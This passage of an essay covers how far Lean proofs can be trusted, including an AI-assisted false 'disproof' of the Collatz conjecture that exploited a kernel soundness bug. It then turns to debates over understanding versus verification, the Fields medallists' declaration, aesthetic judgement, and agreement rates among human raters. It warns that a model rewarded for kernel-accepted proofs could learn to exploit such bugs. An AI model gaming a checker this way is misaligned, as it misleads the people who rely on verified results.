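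Comparator, the tool the manual recommends for those, resolves most of the third question, whether the code proves the theorem as stated. The example on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, permits the usual three axioms. `propext` treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

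The axioms a proof uses can change even if the proof file doesn't. The website's agents had a one-line proof that used two of the axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0, because Lean had started using a different lemma from its library. The theorem still meant the same thing, so the change mattered only because the site had promised readers proofs without `Classical.choice`.

Any proof also depends on the axioms being consistent. Logicians began to worry about this in 1901, when Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. Hales describes the two solutions that followed: axioms for set theory that rule out such sets, and type theory, which makes it impossible to write them down. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory.

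Lean's theory is known to be consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", are consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, a 2026 paper by Bresolin and Mamino, shows that Lean's theory and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean therefore assumes slightly more than ordinary mathematics does, but a contradiction in its theory would be as serious for set theorists as for Lean's users.

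### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in the kernel is a more practical worry. In 2023 a Lean user wrote that Lean accepting a proof from someone untrustworthy "doesn't mean much" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). The user thought this was probably not a big issue because people didn't usually use Lean in adversarial situations, and the most realistic danger they could think of was a dishonest scientist.

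The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that worked only because it exploited a soundness bug. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of Nanoda, the separate kernel that later checked Anthropic's Fermat proof.

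Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a proposition that can never be true. Anything follows from a proof of False, so the same bug could equally have been used to "prove" the conjecture. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. They released a corrected version the same day. The release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advised anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

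The two kernels had different bugs. Lean's kernel omitted a necessary check on one kind of type definition. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed the week before. The false proof relied on both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

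Other discoveries from that summer support his explanation. A few days before Kumar published his repository, Lean's developers fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that proofs checked with comparator, as recommended, were not at risk from it. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which the developers fixed. They also added tests for the Collatz bug to Lean Kernel Arena, so anyone who writes a new kernel will find out if it has the same fault.

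### Whether to trust the kernel anyway

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's design makes bugs of this sort more likely. Paulson (2026), *Why is it all in the kernel?*, contrasts Lean with systems that assume a few simple principles and derive everything else from them. Building up such things as recursive functions in these systems takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake in that work can't produce a false theorem, because the work is done outside the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated type definitions, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Paulson says that Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar design, has had soundness bugs in its rules for recursive functions. Isabelle has had a few soundness bugs as well. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, or best of all Candle, a verified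 version of HOL Light.

He is also sceptical about using a second kernel. When he wrote, he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and nanoda had just missed one. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found. That answers part of the objection, although Selsam was deliberately looking for faults and nobody had used them in a published proof. The release notes for a later version of Lean, however, describe another false proof that both the main kernel and nanoda accepted. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it, though lean4lean had shared the Collatz bug.

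A second kernel helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. According to Artificial Wasteland, Lean 4.36.0 comes with four additional kernels. One has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of False, and another is a Rust translation of that kernel.

The strongest reason to keep trusting Lean is that developers can recheck every existing proof after they fix a kernel. The official kernel gets through Mathlib in about half an hour, whereas somebody would have to reread all the papers that a careless referee had reviewed. An honest mathematician was also unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary source code does make the missing check. The risk is greater with AI-written proofs, especially if developers train a model by rewarding proofs that the kernel accepts, since a proof that exploits a bug earns the same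 reward as a real one.

For most people who rely on a checked proof, the statement deserves more suspicion than the kernel. A false proof could get past several up-to-date kernels only if they all shared an undiscovered fault or each had a different one, but a reader who overlooks a single word such as "some" can be misled by a wrong statement.

### Reading the statement instead of the proof

In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) argues that people should shift their effort from proofs to statements. Once the statement is correct, he argues, the proof only has to exist, at least in theory. He allows two exceptions: someone may have to adapt a proof about a program when the program changes, and a complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. To show how much work proofs used to take, he cites seL4, a verified piece of operating-system software whose engineers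 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program.

AI can now do much of the work of formalising proofs. Hales led the formalisation of the Kepler conjecture's proof, which by his estimate took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's agents finished formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem's statement is only one line. Buzzard says any mathematician competent in Lean could spot the missing condition in his example.

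Comparing a formalised theorem with its paper takes far less time than refereeing the paper. If an expert needed half an hour for each of OpenAI's 290 formalised theorems, the whole job would take 145 hours, or less than four working weeks, whereas a referee can spend months on a single difficult paper. The comparison would also have turned up all 38 or so cases in which the code proves something other than the main theorem. Somewhat surprisingly, nobody had done it by November.

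A checked proof saves the reader less work when the definitions are new. A group theorist who wanted to be sure of the classification would have to read 5,600 lines of Lean, in which one wrong symbol could define a different group. That is still far less than reading the proof, but it is slow, expert work, and Lean's kernel can't catch her mistakes. The work would not need repeating if experts reviewed the definitions and added them to Mathlib. The next person to state a theorem about sporadic groups could then use them in a single line.

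Experts may not be able to review definitions as fast as AI writes them. A new project aims to translate all known mathematics into code, and its founder, Jared Lichtman, has asked people to imagine a trillion lines, compared with 2.5 million in Mathlib. Avigad and colleagues support formalising mathematics on a large scale but fear that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. A mistake in a definition that nobody has read could change the meaning of thousands of theorems that depend on it, and every proof would still pass the kernel.

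A person who can't follow a proof may also be unable to understand the statement it proves. The woman who asked an AI for a formal proof could learn enough Lean in a few days to check that a one-line theorem about whole numbers is the one she wanted. If she had asked for a theorem about the sporadic groups, she could use the kernel to check that the proof was valid, but she would need a group theorist to explain what it proved.

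## What mathematicians value in a proof besides correctness

Lean's kernel would accept a proof that 7,919 × 6 = 47,514 just as it would accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its verdict doesn't show that the first is a school exercise and the second went unproved for more than 350 years. Mathematicians care about that difference, and about whether a proof shows why its theorem is true, whether its definitions will make later work easier, and whether it is elegant. A program can determine whether the proof is valid, but these other questions are judgement tasks.

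A school-level theorem illustrates the difference between proving something and explaining it. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2. One proof checks the formula for n = 1 and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next, because adding n + 1 to n(n+1)/2 gives (n+1)(n+2)/2. Another proof writes the numbers in a row, with the same numbers in reverse underneath:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} 1 & 2 & \cdots & n-1 & n \\ n & n-1 & \cdots & 2 & 1 \end{array}$$

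Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n+1), and one row makes half of that. Lean's kernel would accept either proof. Most people would probably say that the second shows where the formula comes from, while the first is only useful to someone who has already guessed it, but a guess about what most people would say is weak evidence. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) complain in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* that philosophers writing about mathematical explanation tend to present an example, announce that it does or doesn't explain, and expect readers to agree.

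Importance is even harder to judge from a proof alone. In a July 2026 stage discussion between three mathematicians, Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Alex Kontorovich said that nobody would care about Fermat's equation for its own sake, but that attempts to solve it led to one discovery after another. For example, every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, but if √−5 counts as a whole number too, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of those four factors splits any further. Number theorists had to build new theories to handle this. Kontorovich's other example was the question of whether Euclid's postulate about parallel lines follows from his other four. It looked pointless, and a referee in the year 300 would have had little reason to score it highly, yet two thousand years later it led to Einstein's general theory of relativity.

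### Understanding and belief

In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised speculative mathematics in a paper. One of their examples was William Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes, for which he had never published a full proof. Thurston replied the next year in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, where he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics and treated proving theorems as only part of the answer. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work.

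One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn this from the computer's work. In his view, the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

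He also described how, as a young man, he quickly solved many of the main problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although he thought there were still interesting questions to answer. He attributed this partly to his papers, which were hard to follow for anyone without his background. Later he spent more time helping other people learn his way of thinking.

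In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but said that he had steered the discussion away from reliability. They thought his analysis might be better suited to other sciences, which have far weaker tools for establishing reliability than mathematics does.

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis claimed in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal proofs about software would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. Nobody would do that with a long, dull proof that a program works. Even in mathematics, they remarked, only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of theorems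 published every year "come to be understood and believed" by many mathematicians (quoted in Koenig, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, 2014).

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor. He has since said that the paper made some excellent observations but compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. Lean has also separated belief from understanding, the two things in that quotation. Specialists believe OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof because Lean's kernel accepted it, but hardly any of them understand it. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that belief needs the social process, at least once proof checkers became good enough, though understanding still seems to need something like it.

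### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that proof, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including himself (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies' push to use famous problems as a benchmark is harming mathematics.

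In the medallists' account, anyone who solved a famous problem in the past had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing the idea and giving talks on it, simplifying it until it could go into a student textbook. A company that rushes to announce a proof without a proper write-up leaves the rest of that work to people who may not want to do it. The theorem is then true and checked, but the proof is no longer evidence that anybody has learned anything. The medallists add that professors often choose problems to develop their students' skills.

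Two declarations in 2026 treated human understanding as the main goal of mathematics. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes the first, the Leiden Declaration, which 16 people began drafting after a conference in the Netherlands. The declaration makes recommendations to mathematicians, their societies, policymakers and the AI industry. By 11 June, nine days after its release, more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it. More than 7,000 people signed the second declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

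Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from when he was about 11 and trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

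$$\begin{array}{ccccccccc} 1 & & 8 & & 27 & & 64 & & 125 \\ & 7 & & 19 & & 37 & & 61 & \\ & & 12 & & 18 & & 24 & & \\ & & & 6 & & 6 & & & \end{array}$$

He discovered that if you start with nth powers, you always end up with a row of the same number, n!, which is 1 × 2 × … × n. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when he met difference sequences in class years later, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

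Gowers didn't sign because he doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some solve problems in order to understand things, while others, including Gowers, want to solve problems and see understanding as an important means to that. He did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. This is a fair objection to the word "primary", but it is a weaker response to the complaint about how companies present their proofs, since a problem-solver also needs to understand a new method before using it on another problem.

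Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists more fundamentally. In his reply, published by Proofs and Prompts, he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians are already used to computer-assisted proofs, and to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. They routinely cite theorems they haven't fully digested. He says that building on a machine's formally verified proof would only add to their tools. He compares the change to GPS, which nobody regrets for making the difficult skill of finding longitude unnecessary.

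Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything she uses. But when she cites a theorem she hasn't digested, she can usually ask somebody about it. Different people understood different parts of the classification, whereas there may be nobody who understands some of the AI proofs at all. The comparison with GPS suits an engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true. It is less convincing for someone who wanted to understand why it is true and gets only a verdict.

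An AI proof can also lead to understanding. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kontorovich told Quanta Magazine that about a week later, people used ideas from the disproof to settle the unrelated sum-product problem. Avigad and colleagues, who criticise how OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof, cite the unit-distance work as an example of a company presenting a result well. So the medallists' complaint is more about how companies choose and present results than about machines finding them. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) makes the same distinction about OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which he says contain some tremendous ideas but are atrociously written.

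Another reply, by the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, is that mathematicians are partly responsible for this. Universities count papers when they hire, and journals compete for results. Doğan thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations" as well as for new proofs. That would reward what the medallists say they value, but no kernel can check an explanation, so hiring committees would have to read them and decide which were good.

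### Code that a team threw away

A formal proof can be correct but of little use to the next person who works on the subject. Its usefulness depends partly on its definitions. Suppose a library defined prime numbers so that 1 was one of them. Then 6 would be 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and every theorem about unique factorisation would need an extra clause to exclude 1. The kernel would accept all of those theorems, but an experienced mathematician would change the definition.

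In 2016 Maryna Viazovska, one of the 25 medallists, proved how densely identical spheres can fit together in eight dimensions. A group of mathematicians was already formalising her proof in Lean when, in February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce its own code for her results. Avigad and colleagues say the company "tried to hijack" the project. The original team kept going and tried to clean up the AI's code for use in the project. This took more effort than it was worth, so the team threw the code away and wrote its own, still with a lot of help from AI.

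As with Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody had seriously doubted the result. Avigad and colleagues want formal proofs that mathematicians can generalise, connect to other subjects and reorganise as they find better concepts. They expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value because it can't be used in these ways, and they conclude that "a lousy formalization" of existing results is worse than none. Buzzard is carrying on with his own version of the Fermat proof.

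The sphere-packing case only partly supports that conclusion. The team lost some time on the AI's code but still wrote a better version. A bad library would be worse than nothing only if it stopped people from building a good one, perhaps by using up the money or by leaving too little credit for anyone to bother doing the job properly. Avigad and colleagues fear both, though they are discussing the formalisation of all of mathematics, not a single theorem. AI may soon be able to do the cleaning up as well, but it would need to identify which definitions are worth keeping, and the kernel can't determine that.

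### Whether mathematicians agree about beauty

No program measures how beautiful or useful a proof is. That would matter less if mathematicians all agreed on these qualities, because anyone could then ask one. Researchers have tested how far mathematicians agree, with mixed results.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read. The participants then rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The researchers looked for groups of adjectives that tended to go together, and found that the ratings varied along four largely independent dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. They also calculated how closely each adjective's ratings followed those for "beautiful", on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

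| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| ingenious | 0.60 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| useful | 0.32 |
| rigorous | 0.22 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

In these ratings, beauty and simplicity are almost unrelated, although many mathematicians have said that beautiful proofs are simple. The researchers suggest that simple proofs may just be easier to remember when someone asks for a beautiful example. The low figure for "rigorous" means that a proof's rigour is a poor guide to its beauty. The results for "enlightening" and "explanatory" are harder to interpret, because the two words seem close in meaning but have very different scores.

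Each participant had a different proof in mind, so this study could not show whether they would have agreed about the same one. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein therefore gave 112 mathematicians one proof and 20 adjectives. The theorem is that if a finite number of points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove it, pair each line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line, and choose the pair with the smallest distance between line and point. If the chosen line contained three of the points, at least two of them would be on the same side of the spot directly below the chosen point (one of the two might be on the spot itself). Draw a new line from the chosen point to the farther of those two from the spot. The nearer one is closer to this new line than the chosen point was to the old one, which is impossible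 because the chosen pair was the closest. So the chosen line contains exactly two of the points.

*Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of especially beautiful proofs, describes this proof as "simply the best". The mathematicians disagreed widely about it. Fifty-one rated it highly for beauty, precision and usefulness, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the remaining 36 rated it low on everything. About 60% of the participants scored it below the midpoint for aesthetics.

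Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, suspected that some of this disagreement came from the rating scale. Two people may agree that one proof is more beautiful than another but differ about how beautiful a proof must be to deserve four out of five. So the researchers asked people only which of two equations was more beautiful, and used these choices to calculate a score for each of 20 equations. The scores from 24 British mathematicians closely matched those from 24 Chinese mathematicians, with a correlation of 0.85. Both groups ranked Euler's identity, $1 + e^{i\pi} = 0$, first and the same equation from geometry last. British undergraduates largely agreed with them. In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs and agreed almost as closely. They ranked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes most beautiful.

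The rating scale can't explain all of the earlier disagreement, because the 25 mathematicians who found the proof useful but not beautiful were not simply giving low ratings to everything. The newer study also measured agreement between groups by comparing their combined choices. Groups can agree well even when their members often don't, since individual differences tend to cancel out. One person's ratings may also change over time. In an earlier experiment that Sa and colleagues describe, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations for beauty twice, two or three weeks apart, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only about 0.61. The second scale had just three levels, which may partly explain why the correlation wasn't higher.

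A proof's reputation can also affect how mathematicians rate it. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, a follow-up with 203 mathematicians, Inglis and Aberdein told half of them that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who weren't, but it made no difference to applied mathematicians' ratings. It may therefore be better not to tell mathematicians whose proof they are reading when asking for their opinion of an AI's proof.

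### New rules for a conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide quickly what it values besides correctness. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably could not answer basic questions at the conference. The organisers also worried about the number of submissions. STOC had about 800 in each of the previous two years, and they expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if they did nothing.

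STOC's organisers limited each author to five papers. Authors must put their names on submissions, which used to be anonymous, and the organisers publish every paper. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. The most unusual rule requires a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which one of the authors explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and why the result is interesting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare slides with AI, but a human author has to appear on screen and give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

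The video is a test of understanding, and reviewers have to judge it for themselves. The organisers say the paper is the main thing they evaluate, yet they let reviewers reject it for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could be unfair to a nervous speaker with an excellent theorem, although the organisers say they don't care about production quality. The test may also be fairly easy to pass, because an author could learn a good explanation from the AI that wrote the proof, and reviewers can't question a recording. But an author who learned the explanation well enough to give a clear half-hour talk would have learned something about the proof, which is part of what the organisers want.

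Even with the limit of five papers, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. There might have been more without the rules. STOC's organisers call the rules an experiment and will announce the accepted papers in February 2027. The organisers of FOCS, a similar conference, are still deciding what to do. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority, and list selecting the best work and spreading understanding as separate options.

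## Why people disagree about aesthetic quality, and by how much

The 112 mathematicians Inglis and Aberdein tested had no reason to doubt that the proof they read was valid, but they disagreed widely about whether it was beautiful. People who judge stories, poems and pictures disagree in the same way, and they have no equivalent of a proof checker to settle even part of the question. Philosophers have tried to explain such disagreements since the eighteenth century, and three of their accounts have quite different implications for writing a program that checks for beauty.

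### Hume, Kant and Sibley

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepts that beauty exists in the mind of the observer, which seems to make everyone's feelings equally right. But he notes that people don't act as if they believed this. They would find it as absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton as to say a molehill was as high as a mountain.

Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain why some people judge art better than others. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume says the men would have been just as good at tasting if nobody had found the key, though it would have been harder to prove. He thinks some readers are likewise better than others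 at noticing what is in a poem. In his view, a good critic has good sense, a delicate imagination, practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice, and the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. He also counts lasting appeal as evidence of quality, because Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years after he had pleased them in Athens and Rome.

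If Hume is right, the nearest thing to a checker is a panel of good critics. A program could at best predict their verdicts, and whoever built it would first have to choose the panel. Hume says that whether someone is a good critic is a question of fact, but he admits that people will argue about it. The test of time can't be applied to a new story, and its results can contradict a good critic's judgement. Hume also thought it absurd to say that John Bunyan was as good a writer as the essayist Joseph Addison, but today *The Pilgrim's Progress* has far more readers than Addison's essays.

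In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant argues that a person who calls a flower beautiful expects everyone to agree, as if beauty were a property of the flower. She doesn't expect this when she says she likes its smell, which gives some people a headache. Yet she can't prove that the flower is beautiful. If Kant doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it may make him doubt his judgement, but they can't convince him that it is wrong. Nor can a critic who shows that the poem follows all the rules, since Kant would sooner believe that the rules were wrong. He compares this to judging a dish, which he has to taste even if someone tells him that it contains only things he likes.

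This is a more serious problem for a mechanical checker, because even a perfectly accurate one couldn't replace a person's own judgement. Lean lets people accept a theorem without following the proof, but for Kant nobody can accept that a poem is beautiful without judging it for themselves. Suppose a program correctly predicted that 90% of readers would love the short story that the woman in the earlier example asked for. That would be useful to a publisher, and it would tell the woman something about readers, but she would still have to judge the story herself.

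In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Frank Sibley (1959) argues that no list of ordinary facts about a work can guarantee an aesthetic judgement of it. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and slightly curved, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley accepts that the vase is delicate because of features like its colour and curve, but another pale, curved vase might just be insipid, and a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. He contrasts this with words like "lazy" and "intelligent". If someone does enough clever things, we eventually can't deny that she is intelligent.

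Sibley does allow rules about when an aesthetic term can't apply. A painting that consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale background can't be garish. A program could therefore reject some aesthetic claims without being able to confirm any, much as software tests can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none.

If Sibley is right, nobody could write rules for gracefulness like the ones Lean's kernel applies to proofs. He concludes in a later essay, *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, that people can't verify aesthetic judgements "mechanically or by appeal to rules". But he imagines a man with no taste who can often predict them, by studying what other people call delicate and working out some generalisations. A slight change to an object could ruin the man's calculations, and someone could easily trick him with a false explanation.

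A program trained to predict critics' verdicts would be in much the same position as Sibley's man. An image file would give it all the information it needs, since two identical files must be equally graceful. It might be far harder to fool than he is, but that depends on how well it was trained, and an argument about the meaning of "delicate" can't settle it. Its verdicts would still be predictions, and nobody could check them step by step as Lean checks a proof.

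### Four causes of disagreement

Two people may disagree about a story because one of them read it carelessly and, for example, missed the sentence that explains the ending. Hume advises critics to read any important work more than once, because of the "flutter or hurry of thought" on a first reading.

People also disagree because their expertise differs. In an experiment reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a general reader complained that the sentences in one passage were "so unbearably long". The passage imitated David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. A reader who knew his work would have recognized the length as deliberate, even if she still disliked the passage.

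Readers may also have different tastes. Hume thought that a man might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He saw no way to decide between such preferences, because the difference is "blameless on both sides". Two careful, experienced readers can likewise differ over whether they like plain or ornate prose without either being mistaken.

Finally, people may use criteria they can't state. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, but that critics mean different things by these words when they discuss particular works. People can also be wrong about their own criteria. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers after telling them that they had preferred some AI-written passages to passages by other writers. One realised that they had mostly been looking for readability, and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual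 one.

The four causes would produce different patterns in an experiment, and they have different remedies:

| Cause | Pattern to look for | What would reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careless reading | People contradict their own earlier verdicts | A second reading, or more readers |
| Unequal expertise | Experts agree with each other more than beginners do | Training, or a better choice of judges |
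| Different tastes | People repeat their own verdicts but still disagree, even if they are all experts | Probably nothing, though an average can hide it |
| Criteria people can't state | The reasons people give don't predict their verdicts | Comparing examples and discussing them |

Most experiments report only how often different people agree, and this figure combines all four causes.

### What agreement rates can and can't show

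Suppose two critics see the same 100 films. Each likes 70 of them, and they give the same verdict on 70. That sounds like fairly good agreement, but they would often agree even if they decided at random. The chance that both like a film would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the chance that both dislike it would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. They would therefore agree on about 58 films by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

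$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the critics agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Kappa also depends on how many films each critic likes. If each had liked only 50 films, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40, so comparing kappas from different experiments is risky.

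In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the preferences of hired labellers. When two labellers compared the same pair of outputs, they agreed about 73% of the time. It is tempting to assume that one output in each pair really was better and that the labellers sometimes failed to notice. Suppose each labeller picks the better output with probability $q$ and their errors are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

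$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.84. On this assumption, each labeller matches the shared standard about 84% of the time, which is more often than they match each other. Adding labellers would help too, since the majority verdict of three would be right about 93% of the time.

But the labellers could produce the same 73% without any shared standard. Suppose that for every pair, 84% of people prefer one output, 16% prefer the other, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people chosen at random would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. Adding labellers would then only help show which output was more popular. A third possibility is that the labellers share a bias. If most of them favour longer answers, they will often be wrong together, and the formula will overestimate how often they are right.

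Asking the same labellers again would help to separate the first two explanations. If they disagreed only because of random errors, each would contradict herself as often as she contradicted her colleagues, and would repeat only 73% of her verdicts. If they disagreed only because their tastes differed, each would repeat all her verdicts. Real people are probably somewhere in between. The experiment would not detect a shared bias, though, because someone who always picks the longer answer would pick it both times.

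In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge stories, and it matched professional screenwriters' preferences 68% of the time. That could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often two screenwriters agree with each other.

### Whether experts and general readers want different things

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared experts with general readers on the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes in the United States. Each writer chose an author from a list of 50, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work.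 The writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 516 college-educated general readers and collected 10,920 judgements in all.

In a second round, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table's first two rows come from Chakrabarty and Dhillon, whose paper appears to use the same experts' judgements, along with those of 131 general readers. These rows show which passage a majority of three experts or five general readers judged better written. The kappas come from the larger study.

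| Writing quality | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI's passage, prompting only | 17% | 56% |
| Preferred the AI's passage, after training on the author | 62% | 69% |
| Kappa, prompting only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Kappa, after training on the author | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Before the extra training, general readers and experts clearly wanted different things. General readers often said they preferred a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the imagery and whether a passage explained too much. Two experts judging the same pair of passages often pointed to the same flaw, or even the same line.

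The extra training removed most of the difference. This may be partly because the experts had been objecting to habits of AI prose, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, recognised 97% of the first set of AI passages but only 3% of the second. In the first set, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, whereas general readers didn't mind. But clichés accounted for only about a sixth of this effect, so the experts must have been reacting mainly to something else.

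The general readers' kappas are very low. If chance alone would make two readers agree on half the pairs, a kappa of 0.08 means they agreed on about 54%. Yet as a group they clearly preferred the AI's prose, because even a slight leaning shows up across thousands of judgements. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement and attributed it to the readers' diverse tastes. Careless reading or lack of practice would also have lowered agreement, and we can't tell from the kappas which was responsible.

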